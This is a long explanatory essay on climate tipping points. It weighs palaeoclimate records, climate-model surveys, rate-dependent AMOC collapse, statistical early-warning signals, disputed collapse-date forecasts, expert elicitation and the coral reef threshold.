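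Some of the cases are weaker evidence than others. Certain records of the Sahara's drying show a change within centuries, while others show a gradual one over thousands of years. Nobody has identified an outside push that set off each Dansgaard-Oeschger warming, and the ice-age climate may have swung between warm and cold states by itself. Börner and Dijkstra (2026) warn in *To tip or not to tip* that someone who sees only a short stretch of a slow oscillation may mistake one swing for a tipping event. The Younger Dryas is better evidence about the AMOC, since the usual explanation is that meltwater from the North American ice sheet weakened the circulation. But that ice sheet no longer exists, so Greenland is now the only land around the North Atlantic that could supply meltwater on a large scale.

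Even the good cases provide little evidence about warming from today's temperatures. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes points out that the best records cover the last 20,000 years, which began much colder than today, and that records from earlier warm periods are too coarse to identify tipping points reliably. Greenhouse gases are also rising faster now than in any known natural change. The Antarctic case shows an ice sheet growing rather than melting. A large ice sheet has a high, bright surface that helps keep it cold, so it can survive in a climate too warm for it to have formed, and it would melt at a higher level of carbon dioxide than the one at which it grew.

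The record therefore shows that the climate does not always respond smoothly, but it leaves open whether a threshold lies ahead. Scientists use climate models to study that question because models can simulate conditions for which there is no good record. However, according to the same briefing, models still do not reliably reproduce the size of some well-documented abrupt changes in the past.

### Surveys of abrupt shifts in models

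Modelling groups around the world run the same scenarios through their models and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh round. In *Catalogue of strong nonlinear surprises in ocean, sea-ice, and atmospheric variables*, Angevaare and Drijfhout (2026) searched the sixth round, which included 54 models and five emissions scenarios. Their program looked for regions of at least a million square kilometres where something changed far more than the forcing on the climate could explain. A change counted as abrupt only if, among other conditions, the region's largest ten-year jump was at least 4.5 times the normal variation in a simulation without human influence. Separate criteria identified changes that took many decades but left the region in a new state.

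The search found 73 such surprises. Nearly half concerned sea ice, and most of the others concerned ocean currents or the deep winter mixing that helps drive the AMOC. The AMOC collapsed in nine models, usually after 2100 in scenarios with very high emissions, but in two of them it also collapsed in a scenario that meets the Paris Agreement's targets. In one Japanese model, MRI-ESM2-0, the circulation fell to about 3 sverdrups (million cubic metres of water per second) under low, middle and high emissions alike, compared with about 17 today. One would expect the outcome to depend this little on emissions once a self-amplifying feedback has taken over.

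In *Assessment of Abrupt Shifts in CMIP6 Models using Edge Detection*, Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues (2024) searched climate simulations for abrupt shifts using edge detection, a technique computers use to find outlines in photographs. In simulations where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, they found a large abrupt shift in 48 of 57 models.

These counts are easy to overinterpret. Angevaare and Drijfhout chose the word "surprises" because the runs cannot show whether a threshold was involved or whether the change would reverse. The count also depends on the criteria. Didier Swingedouw's group had reported three abrupt collapses of deep mixing in the North Atlantic in the same generation of models, but Angevaare and Drijfhout counted none because similar jumps also occurred in those models without warming. Some surprises come from model errors. Several models produce a second belt of tropical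 rain over the Pacific that does not exist in nature, and one kind of abrupt shift is the fading of this false belt.

Other weaknesses make the surveys likely to miss shifts. Most runs stop in 2100, but an AMOC collapse usually takes longer to complete. Runs extended beyond 2100 made up about 6% of the very-high-emissions simulations but 27% of those that showed a surprise. So if a model shows no collapse by 2100, that is weak evidence that it never would. The models also leave out meltwater from the Greenland ice sheet, which would weaken the AMOC further. On the other hand, many of them may react too strongly to falling air pollution, which would exaggerate the AMOC's decline.

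### How fast as well as how far

The threshold argument assumes that a tipping element tips at some level of warming. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) tested that assumption for the AMOC with the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a climate model. They started from a pre-industrial climate and raised carbon dioxide linearly to about four times its original level at three different rates. They compared these runs with three standard emissions pathways, RCP2.6 (the lowest), RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 (the highest).

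| Run | Rise in carbon dioxide | Warming | AMOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 parts per million a year | 5.5 °C at the end | Stays strong |
| Medium | 2.5 parts per million a year | 2.0 °C when collapse begins | Collapses |
| Fast | 5.0 parts per million a year | 2.0 °C when collapse begins | Collapses |
| RCP2.6 | Low emissions | Stays below 2 °C | Recovers |
| RCP4.5 | Middle emissions | 2.2 °C when collapse begins | Collapses |
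| RCP8.5 | High emissions | 2.8 °C when collapse begins | Collapses |

The AMOC did not collapse in the slow run, which lasted 1,750 simulated years, even though the planet passed 2 °C and warmed by another 3.5 °C. Someone who saw only the medium and fast runs would conclude that the AMOC has a threshold at 2 °C.

The rate of warming matters because the deep ocean takes time to respond to warming at the surface. The AMOC needs surface water in the north to become dense enough to sink. When warming is fast, the surface becomes lighter much sooner than the water below, so it stops sinking. Less salt then arrives from the south, and this salt feedback shuts the circulation down. When warming is slow, the deep water gets lighter at about the same rate as the surface. The North Atlantic also has time to become saltier, because evaporation increases and the shrinking sea ice releases less fresh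 water when it melts.

To check this explanation, van Westen and colleagues built a much simpler model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes. When warming did not affect fresh water in this model, there was an ordinary threshold, and 5 °C of local warming always shut down the circulation if the Atlantic was already fresh enough. When warming reduced the fresh water entering the ocean, as it does in the large model, the circulation continued if the 5 °C of warming came at 0.01 °C a year but shut down if it came at 0.05 °C a year.

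The AMOC in CESM is unrealistically stable. Without warming, it collapses only when modellers add fresh water at about 65 times the rate at which Greenland now melts. Van Westen and colleagues treated a large, constant flow of extra fresh water into the North Atlantic as a correction for this bias, and kept it just below the amount that would cause a collapse by itself. With a smaller correction, the AMOC survived the middle pathway but still collapsed under the high one, so the 2 °C in the table partly depends on the size of the correction they chose. The contrast between slow and fast runs is more reliable because all three ramps had the same correction, but only one large model has produced it.

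If the result holds for the real ocean, the critic is right that there is no particular temperature at which the AMOC must collapse. But there would still be an unknown threshold in how fast carbon dioxide rises, somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 parts per million a year in this version of the model. Carbon dioxide has been rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year, slightly faster than in the medium run. The threshold argument would then be a reason to slow emissions now, whereas a limit on total warming leaves their timing open.

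Modelling groups have since begun to study tipping under a common design, the Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP). Under the protocol of Jones and colleagues (2026), each model receives constant carbon dioxide emissions, adjusted so that it warms by 2 °C per century. At chosen levels of warming, emissions stop for 50 years, and then the models remove carbon dioxide to cool the planet. The pause can reveal changes that continue without further emissions, and the cooling can show which changes reverse. All the participating Earth system models have finished their core runs, according to a status report at DKRZ, the German climate computing centre. Groups presented their first results in Tokyo in the spring, including early comparisons between models, according to the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology's *Tokyo TIPMIP General Assembly and Kyoto CMIP workshop* (2026).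 Since every model warms at the same speed, the core runs cannot show whether slower warming would spare the AMOC.

### Identical emissions, different outcomes

Even the same emissions, released at the same speed, may lead to different results. At NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2023) ran one climate model ten times under a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, changing only the starting conditions, roughly as if the weather had been different on the first day. After 400 years, the AMOC had shut down in two runs and was still operating in the other eight (*AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*).

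The modellers had added no extra fresh water, which earlier shutdown experiments often relied on. Romanou and colleagues traced the split to chance variations in how much sea ice drifted into the far North Atlantic and melted there. Local feedbacks then amplified these variations. Clara Orbe, also at NASA, and her co-authors used the ten runs to isolate the effects of a weak AMOC on the rest of the climate, since all ten had the same forcing.

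Kopp and colleagues use runs like these to question whether the AMOC has a single threshold. If a threshold exists and scientists just don't know where it is, two planets with identical emissions should either both cross it or both stay below it. In these runs the outcome depended on chance, and better measurements of a threshold temperature would not change that.

A less drastic reading, based on the picture of the ball in the valley, is that chance nudges carry the ball over the ridge in some runs but not others. There may still be a level of warming at which the valley vanishes and every run collapses. Below that level there would be a range in which collapse is possible, and more likely as the valley gets shallower. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in mathematical models of ecosystems, where a range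 of critical values replaces a single one.

By the usual statistical standard, two collapses in ten runs are consistent with a true chance of collapse in this model anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Running the model a hundred more times would narrow that range, but we will see only one outcome in the real world. Whether the AMOC collapses or survives this century will not show whether a forecast of a 20% risk was right. Evidence for such a forecast has to come from models and from how well they match the ocean in other respects.

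### A test for whether something has tipped

Neither a sudden change nor a lasting one proves that a system has tipped. A sudden change may follow a sudden push. Börner and Dijkstra point out that even a linear system, which cannot have a threshold, can look irreversible if it has enough inertia, because it lags behind when the push is withdrawn. They propose defining a tipping event as a lasting nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback, and give a test for it that starts by assuming that nothing has tipped.

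1. Choose something to measure, such as the strength of the AMOC, and a push, such as carbon dioxide.
2. Fit a model in which the response is proportional to the push, apart from a delay. This is the null model, the ordinary explanation that the data would have to rule out.
3. Subtract the null model's prediction from what happened. If the difference stays within a set tolerance, nothing has tipped.
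4. If the difference grows beyond the tolerance, check that it lasts. The system has to settle into a new regime for at least as long as the transition took, and a linear model with a new starting point has to fit that regime.
5. Show that a self-amplifying feedback accounts for the size and speed of the departure.

The simplest null model is

m × dx/dt = −(x − x\*) + βF

Here x is the predicted quantity, x\* its value without any push, F the push, β the sensitivity to the push, and m the system's inertia. In the equation, x always moves towards x\* + βF, quickly if m is small and slowly if m is large. Under the null model, the eventual change is always proportional to the push, so doubling the push doubles the change.

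Börner and Dijkstra applied the test to CESM runs with the smaller freshwater correction. The AMOC in this model also oscillates, so they used a version of the null model that allows damped oscillations. They fitted it to the middle pathway, in which the AMOC weakens and recovers. In the fitted model, the AMOC settles at 17.5 sverdrups without external forcing and loses about 3.3 for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The high pathway raises carbon dioxide to a little over three times its pre-industrial level, so a proportional response would leave the AMOC at roughly 12 sverdrups. In the simulation, it ended more than 5 sverdrups below that prediction and stayed there, so by this test the AMOC tipped under the high pathway. Earlier work on the same model had already identified the salt feedback as the cause.

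A claim that the AMOC has tipped can now be rejected if the null model fits after all, if the departure fades, or if nobody finds a feedback strong enough to explain it. This partly answers the complaint that tipping claims are unfalsifiable, because it lets researchers test whether a given change was a tipping event, but not whether a threshold exists somewhere.

The test works only in retrospect because its fourth step requires the new regime to last at least as long as the transition. In the CESM example, Börner and Dijkstra placed the transition between 2026 and 2200, a span of 174 years, so an observer could not confirm it before 2374. This hardly matters in a simulation, because a modeller can run the model to 2500 and look back. For the actual Atlantic, confirmation would come long after anyone could act on it. A growing departure from the null model would be a warning in the meantime,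 though it would be weaker evidence than a passed test.

The result also depends on the null model. With the larger freshwater correction, a rapid rise in carbon dioxide weakens the AMOC, while a slow rise can strengthen it. In this case, a null model with oscillations over decades failed to separate tipping from non-tipping runs correctly, but one with oscillations over centuries classified all four runs correctly. Börner and Dijkstra already knew in which runs the AMOC had collapsed, however. Their result shows that a suitable null model exists, but it is less clear that someone with only a few decades of measurements would have chosen it. They acknowledge that a poor choice can produce false positives and false negatives.

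### How Arctic summer sea ice left the list

Scientists have tested and largely dropped the claim that the loss of Arctic summer sea ice has a threshold. According to Kopp and colleagues, this loss was the first climate tipping point proposed in the scientific literature. The idea was plausible because bright ice reflects sunlight and dark water absorbs it, so losing some ice warms the water and melts more. Past a certain point, the ice might disappear even if the warming stopped.

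If Arctic summer sea ice had a tipping point, its loss should speed up out of proportion to the warming, and the ice should fail to return when the climate cools. Kopp and colleagues report that summer ice instead declines linearly with the forcing. When modellers deleted all the summer ice from a simulated Arctic, it grew back within a few years. Open water loses a great deal of heat in the dark of winter, and thin ice thickens quickly. These effects outweigh the extra sunlight that the water absorbs in summer, so the feedback is too weak to cause runaway loss.

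Most scientists no longer regard summer sea ice as a tipping element, though reviews often still include it. Winter ice remains a candidate. Angevaare and Drijfhout found 22 models in which large parts of the Arctic lost their ice all year round. Winter ice also has a different feedback, in which open water in early winter moistens and warms the air above it, which slows freezing.

Under Börner and Dijkstra's definition, a reversible change can count as tipping if it is nonlinear and lasting. Summer ice would still not qualify, because its decline is linear. But a believer in tipping points could keep a failed candidate on the list by loosening the definition, which would be the kind of rescue Popper warned against.

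The episode is evidence against the criticism that threshold claims can never be tested. Researchers could test the sea ice claim because it specified a part of the climate and a mechanism, and because sea ice responds within years. They can't test claims about ice sheets as quickly when the ice responds over centuries.

### Crossing a threshold without tipping, and tipping later

Börner and Dijkstra used a one-equation system to show that tipping can come well after the forcing crosses a threshold, or even when the forcing never reaches it. The threshold in their system lies at a forcing of 1.0. When they raised the forcing to 0.9 and held it there, the system stayed in its original state, and when they raised it to 1.1, it tipped. With a lot of inertia added, the shift came long after the forcing had passed 1.0 and levelled off. In another version, they raised the forcing only to 0.7, at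 two different rates. The system stayed in its original state at the slower rate and tipped when the rise was about 40% faster.

Climate models show the same delay. In the runs that Angevaare and Drijfhout examined, the AMOC began to decline between 1980 and 2020, with 1.0 to 1.5 °C of warming, and fully collapsed between 2150 and 2250. In CESM, the flow of sinking water that sustains the circulation dropped to almost nothing about 100 years before the AMOC became very weak. Deep mixing in the North Atlantic usually failed about 20 to 30 years before the AMOC's steepest decline.

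In the models, the planet can cross a threshold before the effects are visible, so the claim that it may already have done so is consistent with them. For the AMOC, the models also limit how long this delay can explain a lack of visible change. If sinking in the north had stopped and the circulation were still strong two centuries later, CESM would be wrong about the delay. The delay is longer for ice sheets. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes thinks that the warming needed to melt the West Antarctic ice sheet irreversibly may already have occurred. This would eventually raise the sea by about 3 metres, but the change can take a very long time to appear.

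Because of this delay, a system can still recover after crossing a threshold. Once the ball's valley has disappeared, the ball starts rolling slowly, and if the valley returns while the ball is still on the near side, the ball settles back. In Börner and Dijkstra's simple system, a brief overshoot of the threshold pushed it away from the linear prediction, but the difference then shrank to zero, whereas a larger overshoot tipped it. Hastings and colleagues make the same point about coral reefs, which relatively quick action could rescue even when they are already on their way to another state.

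A slow tipping element, such as an ice sheet, can safely stay past its threshold for longer than a fast one. This weakens the claim that everything is lost once the planet passes a threshold. Acting urgently still matters after that point, because the chance of recovery depends on how far past the threshold the planet goes and how long it stays there.

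## Evidence on where thresholds lie: measurements and expert judgement

Evidence from past climates and models suggests that some tipping thresholds exist, but it gives little idea of how close any of them is. Scientists have therefore also tried to locate thresholds by searching measurements for signs that a tipping element is losing stability, and by asking specialists how much warming they think each element can withstand.

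### Slower recovery as a warning

When warming makes the ball's valley shallower, a nudged ball takes longer to roll back. An ocean current or ice sheet nearing its threshold should also recover more slowly from disturbances, and this should cause a statistical change in measurements before it tips. Scientists call this change an early-warning signal.

When a current recovers slowly from disturbances, a weak month is more likely to be followed by another weak month. This raises the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, so the measurements spread more widely around their average and the variance rises.

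The mathematicians Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, describe this with a simple autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the one before it:

y(k+1) = c × y(k) + θ × η(k)

Here y(k) is the system's distance from its normal state at step k, η(k) is a random disturbance with variance 1, and θ sets the size of the disturbances. The share of any departure that remains one step later is c = e^(−κΔt), where κ is the recovery rate and Δt is the time between measurements. At the threshold, κ falls to zero and c rises to 1, so departures no longer fade. While c stays constant, it is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of y, and the variance of y is θ² / (1 − c²).

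Suppose that θ is 1 and that something pushes the system 10 units away from its normal state.

| c | Distance left after five steps | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 50.3 |

Variance can also rise for reasons unrelated to stability. If c stays at 0.5 but the disturbances double in size, the variance goes from 1.3 to 5.3, the same as if c had risen to 0.9. Stormier weather over the Atlantic could therefore look like a current losing its stability. Bigger disturbances don't change the autocorrelation, but longer-lasting ones raise it.

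To look for the signal in a real record, researchers subtract the slow trend, estimate c in a window that slides along the record, and check whether c rises towards 1. Thompson and Sieber point out that this works only if the climate drifts much more slowly than the system recovers. This condition always fails very close to the threshold, because recovery almost stops there.

Vasilis Dakos and colleagues tried the method on eight abrupt changes in past climates, including the freezing of Antarctica, the ends of four ice ages and the drying of the Sahara. Thompson and Sieber report that c rose significantly before all eight. Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012), in *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, compared two versions of the method and found robust signals before the warming that ended the Younger Dryas. *Early warning signals of the termination of the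 African Humid Period(s)* reports a different signal from a sediment core. The climate flickered, with extreme spells lasting 20 to 80 years, more than a thousand years before it changed permanently.

The signal appeared in all eight records, but every record ended in an abrupt change. The results therefore give little evidence of how often the signal appears when no tipping follows, which someone judging an alarm needs to know as well as how often it appears before tipping.

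The method also needs long records. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, forced the AMOC to collapse in a climate model by adding fresh water. The signals gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

### A date for the collapse

Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, mainly with the RAPID array, a line of moored instruments across the Atlantic at 26.5° north. The review *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting even a decline would take 29 to 67 years of such data, which means waiting until between 2033 and 2071. To get a longer record, researchers use a "fingerprint", another quantity they expect to vary with the AMOC. The usual one is the sea surface temperature in the subpolar gyre, a region of circulating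 water south of Greenland that the AMOC helps to warm.

With this fingerprint, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when the AMOC would tip. Peter Ditlevsen is a climate physicist and Susanne Ditlevsen a statistician, both at the University of Copenhagen. They assumed that the fingerprint X follows

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

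where λ is the push on the system, negative today and zero at the threshold. The term σ dB stands for random disturbances, and A and m are constants that they fitted to the data. While λ is negative, the system has a valley and a ridge, as in the picture of the ball, and they merge when λ reaches zero. The recovery rate is 2√(A|λ|), so it shrinks to nothing as the threshold approaches. They then worked as follows:

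1. They took the fingerprint from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average temperature change, to remove the effect of global warming.
2. They calculated the variance and autocorrelation in sliding windows of about 50 years. Both rose above their normal range from around 1970.
3. They used the variance to work out how far λ was from zero in each window.
4. They fitted a straight line to λ from 1924, the starting year that fitted best, and extended it until it reached zero. This took 133 years and gave 2057.

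A second method, which fitted the equation directly to the data, gave 2065.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's 95% range for the collapse of the AMOC has changed since their April 2023 draft, which gave 2034 to 2128. The article published that July gave 2025 to 2095, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. It now gives 2037 to 2109, and an *Author Correction* appeared in 2025. The University of Copenhagen's press release (2023) said the AMOC would collapse between 2025 and 2095 "with 95 percent certainty" if emissions continued at their present level.

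That wording overstated the result. The 95% range covers the error in fitting the equation, assuming the equation is right. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledged that other mechanisms could be at work, which would increase the uncertainty, and that the collapse might be only partial. The estimate also depends heavily on how they adjusted for global temperature change. In one of their own checks, subtracting it once instead of twice moved the estimate from 2065 to 2123, with a range of 2075 to 2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because that gave the best match to direct estimates of the AMOC between 1957 and 2004.

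Whatever its faults, the forecast is falsifiable. It would be wrong if emissions continued as assumed and the AMOC were still strong long after 2109.

### Why the date does not hold

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested methods for predicting tipping dates on a system that cannot tip. They generated 10,000 artificial records from an equation with no threshold, adding a gradual trend and disturbances that became more persistent over time. The Ditlevsens' direct-fitting method gave a tipping date every time, and a method that extends the trend in autocorrelation gave one in about three quarters of cases.

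If a method always produces a date, that date is not evidence of a tipping point. The Ditlevsens did check that the variance and autocorrelation were rising significantly before estimating a date. But the autocorrelation also rose in the artificial records, for reasons unrelated to a threshold.

Ben-Yami and colleagues also questioned the data. Ships took few measurements of the North Atlantic in the nineteenth century, and the temperature record that the Ditlevsens used fills the gaps with values close to the average. This makes temperatures in the early years look less variable than they were, so the variance rises as the measurements improve. The variance rose over the whole period in only this one of the datasets they compared.

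The assumption that λ follows a straight line is also weak. The line would continue only if carbon dioxide kept rising along its past path, which happens only in a scenario with a rapidly growing fossil-fuel economy. The Ditlevsens' equation does not capture the AMOC's natural variation over decades.

When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method to other datasets, the tipping date ranged from the 2000s to the 3000s. With other fingerprints it went beyond the year 4700. In one set of 200 equally plausible versions of the temperature record, almost a quarter of the dates were infinity for some fingerprints, meaning the AMOC never tips. They summarised the range as 2050 to infinity. *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026) continued the exchange and again rejected dating a collapse this way.

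The criticism leaves part of the original finding intact. Ben-Yami and colleagues distinguish predicting a tipping date from detecting a loss of stability. Detection is less sensitive to the choice of data, especially when researchers measure recovery instead of variance. Their earlier work still found a significant slowing in the recovery of AMOC fingerprints after allowing for errors in the data. That is evidence that the system has become less stable, but it doesn't show how much stability is left, and the slowing could belong to the subpolar gyre, which may have its own threshold.

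This gives some support to the claim that the threshold is getting closer, but little to the claim that it is close. Niklas Boers, one of the critics of the date, reached a practical conclusion similar to the threshold argument's. He held that such large uncertainties call for more caution than a precise date would, since every tenth of a degree still makes tipping more likely. The slowing is consistent with his claim about each tenth of a degree, which concerns the direction of the risk. Whether greater uncertainty calls for greater caution again depends on which mistake would be worse.

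Other researchers have tried to find a physical warning sign instead of a statistical one. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of the record they analysed. They proposed monitoring how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. Estimates for the present ocean suggested to them that the AMOC is on its way to tipping, but not when it will tip.

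Scientists still disagree about whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) has already weakened. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) contradicts earlier reconstructions in which the AMOC has weakened since industrialisation. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the view that the AMOC is losing stability. Both papers could be right, because a circulation can lose stability before it weakens noticeably.

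### A method without a test case

Johannes Lohmann, a climate physicist at the Niels Bohr Institute, has questioned whether early-warning signals can show what is about to happen. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025), he built a simple model with one box for the warm Atlantic, one for the Labrador and Irminger seas, and one for the Nordic seas. Water sinks in both northern boxes, but they receive different amounts of heat and fresh water. In some versions of the model, sinking stops in one northern box while it continues in the other, so the AMOC collapses in steps.

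The warning signals before each step depended on what Lohmann measured, because his model follows the standard equation only very close to a threshold. An observer who saw a rising variance could not tell whether a partial or a full collapse would follow, or when. This is a problem for the Ditlevsens' forecast, which extends the standard equation back over more than a century. Lohmann's model is too simple to show how likely a stepwise collapse is, but it shows that the same kind of warning could precede a minor change or a calamity.

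In *Predicting tipping points* (2026), Lohmann raised the more basic difficulty that methods for predicting climate tipping caused by human emissions cannot be checked against past cases, as methods for predicting earthquakes or market crashes can, because no such tipping has been observed. He called this a "zero-shot" prediction problem, a term from machine learning, because the first prediction has to succeed without any earlier example. He concluded that the method needs a very strong theoretical basis before anyone relies on it.

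The eight ancient transitions only partly answer this, because they involved different parts of the climate and mostly slower pushes. Lohmann suggested looking for smaller, more recent transitions, such as changes in how deeply water sinks in the Greenland Sea, for which better measurements might show whether the signals work.

Warning signals can come too late when the forcing increases quickly. Lohmann simulated a system under steadily increasing forcing. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the forcing had passed the threshold, just before the system tipped. In practice the signal would be harder to detect, because researchers have only one record and must subtract an uncertain trend from it. A lack of signals is therefore weak evidence of safety when the climate is changing quickly.

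Lohmann also described a catch-22. Early-warning signals are appealing because they should work without a realistic model of the system, but researchers need such a model to know whether rising variance comes from slower recovery and whether a large or a small change will follow. He recommended using models to choose what to measure, checking that the choice fits the suspected feedback, and counting a signal in the data as one line of evidence among several.

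### Asking the experts

If measurements can't locate a threshold, the remaining option is to ask experts to judge what the models, ancient records and measurements together imply. The formal version of this is called expert elicitation. The best-known example for tipping points is *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, which Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published in 2009.

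Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists about five possible changes: a major reorganisation of the AMOC, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a lasting change in El Niño. The scientists could answer with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. These ranges gave a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes, which was 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the 2000 level and 0.56 for warming of more than 4 °C. The planet had already warmed by well over half a degree by 2000, so these levels are higher when measured from pre-industrial times.

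Combining experts' probability ranges requires choices that affect the result. Suppose one expert gives 5 to 20% and another 10 to 60%. Keeping every answer that either expert allows gives 5 to 60%, so the most sceptical expert sets the lower bound. Averaging the ends gives 7.5 to 40%, which neither expert proposed. Estimating the probability that at least one of several events occurs requires another choice, about how the events are related. If three events have probabilities of at least 10%, 10% and 5%, the probability of at least one is at least 10%, however they are related. If they are independent, it is at least 23%. Kriegler and colleagues described their bounds as conservative.

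In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues took a different approach in *Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. They reviewed the research on each tipping element and judged a lowest, a central and a highest plausible threshold from it. This is the review that gave the AMOC the wide range already mentioned. Some of its estimates, in degrees of warming above pre-industrial levels, are:

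| Tipping element | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Amazon rainforest | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| AMOC | 1.4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| East Antarctic ice sheet | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

Some thresholds are much more uncertain than others. The range is one degree wide for coral reefs and 6.6 degrees wide for the AMOC. Warming has already passed the low ends of the ranges for Greenland and West Antarctica, where ice responds so slowly that a crossing would not yet be visible.

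Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, used these ranges to estimate how many elements would eventually tip if warming stopped at various levels. They treated the lowest, central and highest estimates as the 5%, 50% and 95% points of a lopsided bell curve. They also calculated what would happen if warming exceeded 1.5 °C for only a century.

| Peak warming | Elements that tip if warming stays there | Elements that tip if warming exceeds 1.5 °C for 100 years |
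|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1 to 4 | – |
| 2 °C | 4 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| 2.7 °C | 7 to 10 | – |
| 3 °C | 8 to 11 | 4 |
| about 4 °C | 10 to 13 | – |

One estimate is that the world might avoid tipping all of the elements if it spent less than 30 years above 1.5 °C and peaked below 2.5 °C. The Greenland ice sheet has a low threshold but would tip only after more than 10,000 years above 1.5 °C. The calculation leaves out interactions between elements and assumes that every element has the same simple kind of threshold. The counts also treat the loss of coral reefs and the loss of an ice sheet as one event each, although their effects differ greatly.

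### Low probability and unknown probability

The review gave three low-confidence values for the AMOC's threshold, but Ritchie and colleagues needed a complete probability curve. This difference affects estimates of how likely the threshold is to lie below 2 °C.

If 1.4 °C is the 5% point and 4.0 °C the 50% point, the probability of a threshold below 2 °C is between 5% and 50%, because 2 °C lies between those points. The estimates imply nothing more exact. Spreading the probability evenly between 1.4 and 4.0 °C gives about 15%, and a normal distribution gives about 10%, but the extra precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

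The range from 5 to 50% is an imprecise probability, a range used when the evidence does not support a single number. A range can distinguish a low probability from an unknown one. If there is good evidence that an event is unlikely, the range is narrow and near zero, say 1 to 3%. If the probability is unknown, the range is wide, and in the extreme case it runs from 0 to 100%. A single number does not show this difference. Someone might say 50% for both a fair coin they have tossed a thousand times and a bent coin they have never seen, but only the figure for the fair coin would rest on evidence.

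The IPCC's treatment of the AMOC has the same problem. Its Sixth Assessment Report still judged that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but, as *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes, it lowered its confidence in that judgement from "high" to "medium". Someone who read only the conclusion would miss this change. A 2025 *Nature* commentary, *Atlantic circulation could be more resilient to global warming than was thought*, pointed the other way, reporting an analysis suggesting that a total collapse this century is unlikely.

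Some assessments, such as *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, vary how they report uncertainty to suit the evidence. It gives some limits at several levels of likelihood and others as a central estimate with a range. Readers can then see which limits have more support, unless someone later converts them all into the same kind of curve.

A critic may object that the precision of all these numbers is invented. Asking 43 people to guess does not produce knowledge that none of them has. Many of them rely on the same few models, so their agreement may count for little more than one opinion. People who study tipping elements may also be more inclined than other scientists to expect tipping. Most seriously, experts on ice sheets never learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, so nobody can check whether events the experts give a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the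 time. Lohmann's difficulty therefore applies to expert judgement too.

A bounded range is still informative. If the experts had no idea, their honest answer would be 0 to 100%, and Kriegler and colleagues would have found no lower bound above zero. The review's ranges also differ as one would expect if evidence had shaped them. They are narrow for coral reefs, which scientists can watch, and very wide for the AMOC, at 6.6 degrees. Someone trying to make a guess sound precise would probably not give so wide a range.

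The objection is strongest against the counts of elements at each level of warming, which depend on assumed curves, so "four to seven" is not a measurement. It is weaker against the lower bounds, which are much weaker claims. A critic who wants to dismiss the bound of 0.56 for warming above 4 °C has to explain why most of the experts' reasons are bad, not just say that they had none. But that bound covers five changes over several degrees, so it gives almost no support to the claim that a particular threshold is within the next few tenths of a degree. For the AMOC, expert judgement shows at most that such a threshold is possible and that its probability is poorly known.

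### Coral reefs, where the test has begun

Warm-water coral reefs are the exception, because warming has already reached their estimated threshold and they respond within years. When the sea stays too hot for weeks, corals expel the algae that feed them and turn white. They can recover from this bleaching, but many die if the heat lasts or returns too soon.

The Global Tipping Points Report 2025, by 160 authors from 23 countries, states that warm-water reefs are already crossing their thermal tipping point at 1.4 °C of warming and are suffering unprecedented dieback. It puts the threshold at about 1.2 °C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues had put it at 1.5 °C in 2022.

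Other reef scientists dispute this. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs are in decline, but pointed to emerging evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs could remain viable even at 2 °C. The disagreement is partly about how well corals can adapt. Heat kills the most sensitive corals first, so the survivors and their offspring may tolerate higher temperatures, but nobody knows whether they can adapt as fast as the sea is warming.

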